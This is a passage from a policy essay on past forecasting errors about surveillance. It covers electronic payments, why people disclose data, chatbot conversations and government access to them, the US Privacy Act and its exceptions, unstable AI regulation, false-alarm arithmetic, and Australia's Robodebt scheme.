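4. how quickly it gets there, since knowing where someone was last month is much less useful for following them

A subcommittee lawyer suggested that people would be safe if they could still choose cash. Armer thought the option would give little protection unless people used it often. He imagined a husband who pays for everything electronically, then withdraws cash to buy his wife a surprise birthday present. The withdrawal stands out on the monthly statement because he never usually makes one. One person's privacy also depends partly on what other people do, because cash hides a buyer only if many others use it too.

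Armer went further in 1975, when he told the Senate about a 1971 exercise, recounted in Reason's *How Your Digital Purchases Could Serve the Perfect Surveillance Network*. A group of experts had two days to imagine they were advising the KGB and design an unobtrusive system for watching everyone in the Soviet Union. They decided they could hardly do better than an electronic payment system, which would also do the country's accounts and so have an innocent reason to exist.

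This was an unusually good forecast, although Armer did not expect companies to be the main danger. He wrote in 1975 that he wasn't worried about bankers invading his privacy, but he feared they would be unable to resist a government that wanted their records. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed records of international transfers from SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. The public found out only in 2006. By 2024 Americans made only about 14% of their payments in cash, according to the Federal Reserve. Armer said much less about firms that would make money from the records, for example by selling advertisements.

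### Why people hand data over

When people disclose data, they usually get the benefit immediately, while any harm is uncertain and may come years later. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, adds that the harm often comes from combining facts that each seemed innocuous when disclosed. A shopper who joins a loyalty scheme for the discount can't know what a company will be able to infer from a decade of grocery purchases.

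Default settings also matter, probably more than most people think. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein tested this with 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Each woman received a gift card for completing a short survey. One card was worth $10 and was anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers could link purchases made with it to the shopper's name. Some women were given one card and could swap it for the other, while others chose between the two.

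| What the shopper faced | Share who ended up with the anonymous card |
| --- | --- |
| Already held the anonymous card | 52.1% (37 of 71) |
| Chose, with the anonymous card described first | 42.2% (35 of 83) |
| Chose, with the identified card described first | 26.7% (16 of 60) |
| Already held the identified card | 9.7% (6 of 62) |

Every group in the table had the same two options, and privacy always cost $2. Yet shoppers who started with privacy were more than five times as likely to end up with it as those who started without. In a further group, where the anonymous card was also worth more, 95.7% took it, so confusion alone doesn't explain the difference. The sample was small and all female, and the data would have gone to researchers rather than to a company. But even for these women, it is hard to tell from the results how much privacy was worth.

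The law can set the default for whether companies may use people's data. People in the European Union must opt in first, while in the United States a company can usually treat silence as consent if its privacy policy discloses what it does with the data (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023).

Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, found that even smaller nudges change what people do. In 2014 a student project offered $100 in bitcoin to all 4,494 undergraduates at MIT, and 3,108 signed up. Each needed a digital wallet, and the wallets differed in how well they hid transactions from the public, the wallet company and the government. The researchers listed the wallets in random order, and the order noticeably affected which one students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. The researchers also asked students for their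 friends' email addresses, and students were much less protective of their friends' privacy when offered pizza. Reassuring but irrelevant information also made students less careful.

MIT students knew more about computers than most people, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Free bitcoin might have attracted students who cared little about privacy, but that wouldn't explain why the order of a list mattered.

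Other services are hard to refuse. Acquisti and colleagues noted that some people could listen to music on Spotify or comment on *Los Angeles Times* articles only by going through Facebook, which tracked them under their real names. Checking what one is agreeing to also takes a lot of work. Solove cites an estimate that reading every relevant privacy notice would take a person about 201 hours a year, or five working weeks.

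Advertising gives companies a reason to keep asking for data. Solove describes a survey about Gmail from when Google scanned messages to choose advertisements. People rated the scanning 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% would pay for a version without it, and the median amount they would pay was $15 a year. If each of them paid that amount, the revenue would average about $5 a year across all users. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, or roughly $48 for each person who used its apps on a typical day. The comparison is rough because the services differ, but it suggests that companies have little financial reason to give up advertising revenue for such fees.

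Mainframe-era forecasters had little reason to expect firms to collect data that people handed over for convenience. They assumed that files were expensive and that only an organisation with a specific purpose, such as catching criminals or granting loans, would pay to keep them. Advertising made it profitable to keep data on people who weren't suspected of anything.

### Whether this is really voluntary

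One could reply that the forecasters were right that citizens would be unwilling and wrong only about who would take their data. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response to surveillance and argue that companies' routine practices encourage it.

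*The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) reported on telephone interviews with 1,506 American internet users. 91% disagreed that a discount was a fair exchange for a company collecting information without their knowledge, and only about 4% agreed with all three statements that described such trades as fair. Yet 43% said they would let a supermarket collect data on their groceries in return for discounts. More than half of the sample did not want to lose control of their data but believed they already had.

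This is good evidence that people dislike the bargain, but weaker evidence that they accept it out of resignation. Turow and colleagues found that 57% of those who took the supermarket's offer were resigned, but so were more than half of all respondents. They found no statistical relationship between being resigned and accepting the discounts, so resigned people may have been just as common among those who refused.

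Solove reaches a similar position with a different argument. People say they value privacy but give it up for very little, which is known as the "privacy paradox". Solove thinks there is no paradox, because saying that privacy matters is a general judgement about society, while giving a shop an email address is a decision about one risk in one place. People face thousands of such decisions, and anyone who tries to make them all carefully will fail. Even Solove, an expert on privacy law, admits giving up on trying to stop unwanted catalogues.

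A newer experiment tested whether people who give up their data are giving in to temptation or are unsure of the risk. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, offered 357 Americans a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink. They could choose at once or wait a week for more information about the website. Cofone reasoned that people who fear temptation will pay to commit early, whereas people who are unsure of the risk will pay to wait. So waiting cost $1 in one group, and deciding early cost $1 in another.

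The share who waited fell from 22% to 14% when waiting cost a dollar, and the share who locked in the private voucher fell further, from 25% to 10%, when deciding early cost a dollar. Cofone concludes that uncertainty is the main reason for disclosure. The result is consistent with this, but only 17 people paid to wait and 12 paid to lock in their privacy, so it could easily have come out differently.

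Cofone wants companies to explain more clearly what they do with data, and people to have a right to delete it later. The case for deletion seems stronger. Athey and colleagues found that giving people more information about the trade-offs did not stop them from acting against their stated preferences. In the 2015 survey, people who knew more about marketing were more likely to accept the discounts.

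Apple's 2021 change to its phones is more informative than any of these studies. Apps now had to ask before they tracked people across other companies' apps and websites, and refusing took one tap. In the first months, only about a quarter of users agreed. Meta expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Most users had allowed the tracking for years, so their earlier behaviour was poor evidence that they didn't mind it. But they kept using the apps, which still recorded what they did there.

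The objection therefore applies to anyone who infers that people don't care about privacy. It doesn't make the old forecasts right, because willing and resigned users supply the same data, and a forecaster who watched only for government compulsion would have missed it either way. But resignation does matter for predicting what happens next, because people who are resigned rather than content will probably support a law or a setting that makes refusal easy, as Apple's setting did.

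### What people tell chatbots

The first sign that people would confide in a machine came in 1966, the year of the congressional hearings. That January, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. When he suggested recording everyone's conversations, people accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts, which they had typed into a shared computer that other people ran.

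In an experiment in 2000, which Solove also describes, a chatty 3-D assistant asked online shoppers personal questions, many of them irrelevant to the purchase. The shoppers had signed a form agreeing to the sale of their answers to an unnamed company. Most still told the assistant enough for someone to build a revealing profile of them.

OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Most of what they type is mundane. Chatterji and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), classified a large sample of conversations and found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. But people were sending 18 billion messages a week by then, so 1.9% is about 340 million messages a week. That figure leaves out questions about health, money or work, which can also be sensitive.

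Young people seem especially willing to talk to chatbots about their lives. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, although about 93% of the young people had at least one strong friendship in person. The study doesn't show whether lonely people turn to chatbots or chatbots make people lonely. Many people now disclose things for company, a motive that almost nobody in the 1960s apart from Weizenbaum had reason to consider.

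A chatbot conversation contains more detail than a card payment, and the amount of detail is the second item in Armer's list. A bank's records might show that somebody spent $40 at a pharmacy. The same person may tell a chatbot about their symptoms, say whom they haven't told and ask whether their employer could find out.

The reasons why people hand over data to shops and social networks apply here as well:

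- A chatbot gives a better answer at once if the user describes the problem fully, so every extra detail has an immediate reward.
- Since 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations unless the user turns this memory off.
- The more a chatbot remembers, the more a user loses by switching to another or starting afresh.
- Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose advertisements in December 2025, though not in the European Union. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and says that it doesn't show advertisers the conversations.

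AI agents, which act for their users, need still more data because they can't pay a bill or answer an email without access to the account. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and on December 2, 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, December 2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half. That is under 1% of the number who use ChatGPT, so it is too early to say how many people will connect their bank accounts to an agent.

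People can avoid sending any data to a model's developer by running an open-weight model on their own computer. But that takes some effort and usually means using a weaker model, and smaller inconveniences than these deterred the MIT students.

Recent forecasts about AI are much less likely to leave out companies than the forecasts of 1966 were. Harari's 2018 example of compulsory DNA and medical records resembles the older forecasts, but he also noted that people happily give away their data in return for free email, and AI Now's 2025 report is mostly about companies. Forecasters today may more easily make the opposite mistake of treating company data as a matter for companies alone.

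### How a government gets the data

The law soon partly bore out Armer's fear about bankers. In 1976 the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Miller* that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches did not cover a customer's bank records, partly because the customer had given the information to the bank voluntarily. Congress restored some protection two years later, and in 2018 the Court declined to extend this reasoning to long-term location records from mobile phones. But the basic idea that people can lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a firm survives, so whether people who feel resigned to disclosure are acting voluntarily matters in practice as well as in philosophy.

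For data that an online service stores, American investigators mostly rely on a law from 1986, which Congress wrote with email in mind. What they can get depends on what they show a judge:

1. With a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval, they can get a user's name, payment details and login times.
2. With a court order, they can get further records about the account, but generally not the contents of messages. They must give a judge specific facts that suggest the records are relevant to an investigation.
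3. With a search warrant, they can get the contents. They must persuade a judge that there is probably evidence of a crime in them.

Courts have not fully settled how this law applies to chatbots, but OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant before it hands over conversations.

In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal warrant ordering OpenAI to hand over user data. Agents from the Department of Homeland Security were trying to identify the person who ran a group of child abuse websites. The suspect told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and pasted in some harmless examples, including a story in which Sherlock Holmes meets a character from *Star Trek*. The agents then got a warrant that ordered OpenAI to identify whoever had typed those prompts and to provide that person's other conversations. OpenAI handed over some data, but the agents didn't need it because the suspect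 had told them enough about himself to be found.

Investigators normally start with a person or an account and ask what they wrote, but here they started with the words and asked who had written them. That is possible only if a company keeps everyone's conversations in searchable form. A judge had approved the request, which concerned one person suspected of a very serious crime. Such requests were also rare at the time. Forbes noted that OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and provided information from 132 accounts.

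Deleting a chatbot conversation may not put it out of a government's reach. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times* and other publishers ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. The order applied to new conversations until late September. No government wanted the data in that case, but during those months investigators with a warrant could have obtained conversations that users thought were gone.

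A government can also buy data, usually without asking a judge. In 1968 Armer told the senators about an airline employee who had looked up a passenger's complete itinerary for a stranger, to be helpful. 404 Media revealed in 2025 that a company owned by the major US airlines had been selling passengers' flight records to Customs and Border Protection. A panel of advisers to the US director of national intelligence had already written in 2022 that the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, but that smartphones had had the same effect "without government participation".

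There is little public evidence so far that agencies buy chatbot conversations, but some of these conversations are for sale. In December 2025 the security company Koi found that browser extensions with about eight million users had been copying people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots and passing them to a data broker. Most of the extensions were advertised as privacy tools, and users had agreed to the copying and sharing in a privacy policy that few of them are likely to have read.

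AI agents could make warrants more revealing too. Investigators who want someone's email, bank records and shopping history now usually have to go to several companies, each of which can object. If an agent's developer keeps a log of everything the agent read and did, investigators might get much of the same information from that one company.

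## Treating an early policy victory as permanent

By the end of 1974, Americans who feared government data banks had won twice. Officials had abandoned the National Data Center, and Congress had passed the Privacy Act, which restricts what federal agencies can do with records about people. Sooknanan quotes a claim from the Act's legislative history that the law would make it "legally impossible" for the government to put together "anything resembling a '1984' personal dossier on a citizen". The Act is still in force, but within three years the government had begun large-scale computer matching.

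The mistake is to conclude that a danger is permanently over because a proposal failed or a law passed. It is a framing error because the forecaster tracks the law instead of what officials can do. Someone in 1974 could have correctly predicted that the Privacy Act would still be in force in 2026, and learned very little from this about how agencies would use people's records by then.

Still, it is reasonable to think a law changes the odds. Suppose a government has a 20% chance each year of starting to use some surveillance system, and a law cuts this to 5%. If the yearly chance is *p*, the probability that the government starts within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

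| | Started within 10 years | Started within 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No law (*p* = 0.20) | 89% | Almost 100% |
| Law (*p* = 0.05) | 40% | 92% |

In this made-up example, the law makes a big difference over ten years and very little over fifty. Treating it as permanent amounts to setting *p* to zero. Real risks change over time. A terrorist attack can raise them suddenly, and they may fall once agencies have organised their work around a law. A delay of ten or twenty years is still worth having, though less so if an AI-backed regime could last forever once in place, as some forecasters fear.

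Cornelius Gallagher, who led the House hearings on the data center, did not make this mistake. He told *Look* magazine that welfare departments, credit bureaus, hospitals and police forces were putting their files into hundreds of small computer centers. He compared these to the early telephone companies, which had started separately and then joined up. "They're still data centers, and they can be linked," he said in a passage Holt quotes.

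### Exceptions and definitions in the Privacy Act

Under the Privacy Act, an agency must announce each system of records in the *Federal Register*, give the public thirty days to comment on any new use, and let people see and correct their own records. The first set of announcements filled more than 3,000 pages of small print. The historian Margaret O'Mara thinks legislators of the period went wrong by choosing "to demand data transparency rather than limit data collection". That is a little harsh, because agencies can keep only what is relevant and necessary to their work, although they usually decide for themselves what is necessary.

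The Act's main restriction is that an agency can't disclose a record without the person's written consent unless an exception applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Act Lawsuits and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)* (2025) counts thirteen exceptions. Congress added one in 1982 so that agencies could report people's debts to credit bureaus.

The "routine use" exception has probably weakened the Act most. An agency can disclose records without consent if the new use is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them and the agency has announced that use in the *Federal Register*. The agency initially decides what counts as compatible. Officials relied on this exception for Project Match in 1977, and agencies could later cite that as a precedent. Courts have sometimes taken a stricter view. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that the exception did not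 allow Navy investigators to send a Marine reservist's file to his civilian employer.

Another exception lets an agency's own staff see records they need for their jobs, so broader duties can justify broader access. In January 2025 President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to modernise federal technology, and its staff sought access to tax, payment, personnel and Social Security records. The Congressional Research Service explains that the agencies argued that DOGE staff were now agency employees and needed broad access because their task was broad. Lower courts disagreed about whether to block the access. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records while one of the cases continued.

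The Act also depends on a definition written when agencies kept records in filing cabinets and on magnetic tape. Most of its rules apply only to records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or an identifying number or symbol. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency must actually retrieve records this way, not just be able to. An analyst who asks a computer for everyone who took a certain flight and then rented a van gets a list of names without having entered one. If an agency searches a file only in this way, most of the Act may not apply to that file.

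Congress also left out the parts of the original plan that would have made the Act easiest to enforce. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* describes a bill that would have let anyone harmed sue to stop actual or threatened violations. Under the final Act, people generally can't get a court order to stop an unlawful disclosure, but they can claim damages afterwards if the agency broke the law intentionally or willfully. The Senate had also wanted a permanent privacy commission, but the Act created a temporary one, the Privacy Protection Study Commission, that could only study the subject. In 1977 the commission called the Act a large step forward but found that it had helped the public less than its legislative history suggested it would.

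### Records that the Act doesn't cover

The Act applies only to federal agencies and some of their contractors, so records can fall outside it without anyone breaking or changing a rule. For example, a federal agency that buys data from companies avoids many of the rules that would apply if it collected the same data itself.

State and local governments provide another way around the Privacy Act, which doesn't cover the files that a state keeps in its own "fusion center". Local officials use these centers to combine information from local and federal databases, and the federal government helped pay for them after the attacks of September 2001. *Gutting the Privacy Act* (2021) reports that there were 72 centers by July 2009, and that 27 were connected to a Homeland Security network for moving intelligence to the states.

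The Privacy Act of 1974 also protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents. Congress may have thought this a minor limit at the time, but it excludes many of the people whose records immigration officers now search.

### The 1988 law on computer matching

Rules that officials make for themselves are easier to change than statutes. The budget office issued guidelines on computer matching in 1979, under President Carter, and loosened them in 1982, under President Reagan, without needing a vote in Congress either time.

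As matching spread, Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. It allowed matching and set out how to do it:

1. The agencies sign a written agreement that sets out the match's purpose, legal basis and expected results.
2. A board of senior officials in each federal agency involved reviews the agreement, which normally expires after 18 months unless they renew it for up to another year.
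3. If the match suggests that someone isn't entitled to a payment, officials generally have to check this independently, tell the person and give them time to reply before they stop the money.

The third step helps protect people when the computer is wrong, but the law mostly covers matches about benefits, debts to the government and federal employees. It exempts many matches for tax, law enforcement and intelligence.

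Section 9 of the law lists three things that it does not authorise: a national data bank that combines or links other agencies' records on individuals, direct links between federal agencies' computer systems, and matching that no other law allows. The section is not a ban, though it is easy to mistake for one. Congress can still authorise a link in another law.

The federal government says this is roughly what happened with SAVE, the system states use to check voters' citizenship. The Supreme Court relied on a 1996 immigration law when it let SAVE keep running in September 2026. Two key provisions of that law begin "Notwithstanding any other provision of Federal, State, or local law". The majority thought this wording probably overrides the Privacy Act where officials share information about citizenship. If that reading holds in the final ruling, Congress created a large exception to the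 Privacy Act in 1996 without amending it, and the government didn't make full use of that exception for nearly thirty years.

### Total Information Awareness

In 2002 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme called Total Information Awareness. It aimed to find terrorists by looking for suspicious patterns in huge numbers of records, such as travel bookings and card payments. The columnist William Safire attacked it that November as a plan for a "virtual, centralized grand database". The programme's director, John Poindexter, added to the controversy. He was a former national security adviser whom a jury had convicted of lying to Congress, although a court later overturned his convictions.

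DARPA renamed its Total Information Awareness programme "Terrorism Information Awareness" in May 2003, but the change reassured few people. In September Congress cut off the programme's funding and closed the office that ran it, and many people thought the programme was over.

In February 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that the two most important parts of the programme had moved to a research office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency. The prototype system was now called Basketball, and a project to help analysts anticipate attacks was called Topsail. Congress had allowed work on some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence through a classified annex to the same 2003 law. The programme's research on protecting privacy ended.

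The victory of 2003 still had some effect, since the law allowed officials to use the remaining tools only abroad or against foreigners. But the public could no longer see whether officials obeyed this limit, whereas in 2002 opponents could look up the programme on DARPA's website.

### AI rules since 2023

Rules on AI have weakened in many of the same ways, and much faster. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months later. A forecaster who counted on the order as a lasting safeguard would have had to assume that Biden's party would keep winning elections. The government's AI Safety Institute, created in the same period, survived under a new name and with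 a different emphasis.

US controls on selling AI chips to China have been just as unstable. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) covers the H200, a more powerful chip. After a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it, and in January 2026 the government began to consider applications case by case. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them in November without explaining why. New US export rules had come out the day before, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's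 exit* (2026).

An export licence is a bit like a routine use, because officials can widen the exception without changing the rule. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official, pushed staff to approve H200 sales, sometimes over other agencies' objections. If the report is right, the written policy alone would not have been enough to predict how many chips China would get.

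The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is a statute, so no single leader can revoke it, but its strictest rules have been delayed. These rules concern "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or welfare benefits, and most were due to apply in August 2026. They depend partly on technical standards, and the bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists the missed deadlines as one reason legislators amended the Act in 2026. The high-risk rules now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws.

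Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the original Act demanded too much and that Brussels has "only bought (itself) more time". People who want strict rules worry instead that a legislature that has postponed a deadline once may do so again. But the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules did not repeal them, and it added new bans, which took effect on December 2, 2026. The Act's earlier bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025.

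Several local bans on police use of face recognition didn't last long either. New Orleans banned it in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022. Virginia effectively barred local police from using it in 2021 and let them resume, with conditions, a year later. In 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that New Orleans police had also been getting automatic alerts from face recognition cameras run by a private nonprofit, which may have broken even the city's looser rules. San Francisco kept its 2019 ban, but the *Post* found that its police had asked other forces at least five times to run searches for them.

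Companies can change their own commitments most easily of all. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, and in February 2025 it removed both promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. But that same month it kept its two limits on military use and lost the Department of War's business as a result. A company may keep a promise even when it loses considerable business by doing so, but outsiders can't easily tell in advance which promises it will keep.

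Some new rules also depend on a technical threshold that may go out of date, as the Privacy Act's definition did. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs extra safeguards, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 fell below this threshold but was about as capable as Grok 4, which was far above it. The rule could stay current only if the European Commission uses its power to designate smaller models or change the threshold.

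### The American rules in place in December 2026

Three large states now have laws on the most advanced models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes all three, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) covers the Illinois law in more detail. At the federal level, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump in September, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI). Reuters gives the latest deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

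| Measure | Status | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and don't punish whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
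| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus independent audits every year from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Signed on September 29, 2026; voluntary | Six companies set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 |

These measures show that a defeat isn't permanent either. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and its sponsor introduced SB 53 a year later. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order but later asked companies to hire auditors.

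Like the Privacy Act, the state laws rely heavily on disclosure. SB 53 requires a company to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks but leaves most of the plan's contents to the company. The law is aimed at disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it would not apply to an official who used AI to watch political opponents. It therefore offers little reassurance to people who worry about power concentration.

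Congress could override all three state laws with a single statute. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. But that December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

The Accord is the easiest to abandon, since neither the companies nor the next president has to keep to it. Companies have a mixed record on the earlier voluntary commitments they made to the Biden White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures, and the average was about half of the possible points. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed.

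### Limits that have lasted

Such victories can still have value even if they are not permanent. In 2025 the Justice Department began to demand full voter lists from every state, and sued those that refused. In January 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the case against that state, partly because of the Privacy Act. In October Judge Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the whole policy. On November 2, in *Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026), she refused to suspend that ruling during the government's appeal, and again rejected its arguments under three laws, including the Privacy Act.

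Higher courts may still reverse these rulings, as the Supreme Court seems likely to do with Sooknanan's ruling on SAVE. Even so, the Privacy Act, which Congress passed in response to mainframes, gave people a way to challenge the government 52 years later. The agencies had broken the Privacy Act, but people mostly had to enforce it by suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions.

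Other limits have lasted better. Since the late 1970s Congress has barred the federal firearms agency from spending money to centralise gun dealers' sales records, and a 1986 law prohibits it from setting up a registry of gun owners. Dealers that close have to send their records to the agency, which had more than 900 million by 2021. Although the agency holds these records centrally, the law has kept the most dangerous kind of search difficult for decades. The agency stores the records as images that staff can't search by name, and to trace a gun they may have to look through the pages one at a time. In 2016 government auditors found that two of the agency's systems had broken the spending rule, and the agency deleted the records in one of them.

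A 2008 Illinois law has also held up well. It requires companies to get written consent before collecting people's fingerprints or face scans, and anyone whose rights they violate can sue for at least $1,000. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. In 2021 it shut down its face recognition system and said it would delete more than a billion people's face data. In 2024 the state legislature weakened the law by counting repeated scans of one person as a single violation, but it kept the right to sue. The law doesn't apply to government agencies.

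The gun and face recognition limits have stronger defenders than the Privacy Act. Gun owners are organised, they watch the agency closely, and politicians fear them. In Illinois, lawyers can make a living by finding violations of the face recognition limit. Robert Gellman, who has drafted a replacement for the Privacy Act, calls the Act "somewhat of an orphan" and "no one's privacy priority" in the World Privacy Forum's *From the Filing Cabinet to the Cloud*. Both durable limits also restrict a specific action, such as scanning a face without consent, and neither lets the organisation it restricts write its own exceptions.

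The cases are few and were picked because they lasted, so it is hard to know which of these features matters most. The support of a powerful group might be enough by itself. The features are still worth checking for before relying on an AI rule. In California and New York, only the state can enforce the main duties of AI developers, so a lot depends on who is attorney general. Illinois's audits look more promising because, from 2028, an outside auditor will have to check each company for violations every year. However, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason not to look too hard.

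## Assuming that surveillance and decision systems work as designed

People on both sides of the debate over the National Data Center expected it to work. Economists who supported it promised better statistics at lower cost. A writer in the *Chicago Sentinel* who imagined a list of every pacifist or Roman Catholic in the country assumed that the list would be accurate. Vance Packard likewise imagined a "relentless bureaucrat" who was good at the job.

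Forecasters who make this assumption expect a system to do what its promoters say it will, which is to find the right people, apply the right rule to them and give officials reliable answers. This is a framing error because it tracks the system's purpose instead of its results. Forecasters could correctly predict every system a government will buy and still overestimate how much control officials will get from it, or overlook the people for whom its results are wrong. A system can fail to do what its promoters say even if its software runs perfectly, because officials may have given it bad records or an unlawful rule.

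Cornelius Gallagher didn't make this assumption. Kraus summarises a speech he gave to a computer conference in April 1967, in which he named five threats from a national data center:

1. errors in the data
2. distortions caused by technical malfunctions
3. misuse by people who worked with the data
4. misuse by people with remote access
5. violations of the confidentiality rules

Errors and malfunctions could do harm even if everyone at the center was honest. In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare warned, in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, about oversimplified solutions to complicated problems and the people they would harm. The committee wanted Americans to have the right to see and correct their records, which matters most if the records are often wrong. In 1977 the department began Project Match.

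### An audit of criminal records

Kenneth Laudon's *Data quality and due process in large interorganizational record systems* (1986) reports how researchers compared random samples of a few hundred records from the FBI's national files with the original records held by local courts, prosecutors and police. They found that 54% of the records sampled from the FBI's computerised criminal history file, and 74% of those from its older identification file, were incomplete, inaccurate or ambiguous.

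The file often recorded an arrest but not how the case ended. That is less serious than listing someone else's conviction, so the 54% figure makes the problem sound a little worse than it was. But the FBI also sent these records to employers, and an employer who saw an arrest for theft couldn't tell whether a court had dropped the charge.

Laudon also found that about 11% of the 127,000 or so arrest warrants in the FBI's file of wanted people were no longer valid. Roughly 14,000 people could therefore have been stopped at a traffic light and jailed on an invalid warrant. The government knew much less about Americans than the critics of 1966 had feared, and this made it more dangerous to people whose records were wrong.

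### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a very accurate check produces many errors if a government runs it on everyone. If officials check 250 million people for some kind of wrongdoing and the check wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent, it will produce about 250,000 false flags.

Whether the check is useful depends on how many guilty people there are to find. Let *b* be the share of people who are guilty, *s* the share of the guilty whom the check flags, and *f* the share of the innocent whom it flags. Then the share of flags that are correct is

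*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The table uses *s* = 90% and *f* = 0.1%.

| Guilty people among 250 million | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 | 2,250 | About 250,000 | 0.9% |
| 250,000 | 225,000 | 249,750 | 47% |
| 5 million | 4.5 million | 245,000 | 95% |

Five million people might cheat on their taxes, while 2,500 is probably a high estimate for the number planning a terrorist attack. The same check is therefore good at finding tax cheats but nearly useless for finding terrorists, because police would have to investigate 111 innocent people for each plotter they found. If each investigation took a day, the false flags alone would keep 1,000 officers busy for a year. For half the flags to be correct, the check could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 111,000.

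### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government compared welfare and tax records by computer to find people it had overpaid, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Claimants reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The computer divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight. This method, called income averaging, works for people with steady wages, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

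For example, suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her average income over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned (a simplified rule), an income of A$1,000 would reduce it to zero. The computer would calculate a debt of 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, although she owes nothing. She would then have to prove this, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

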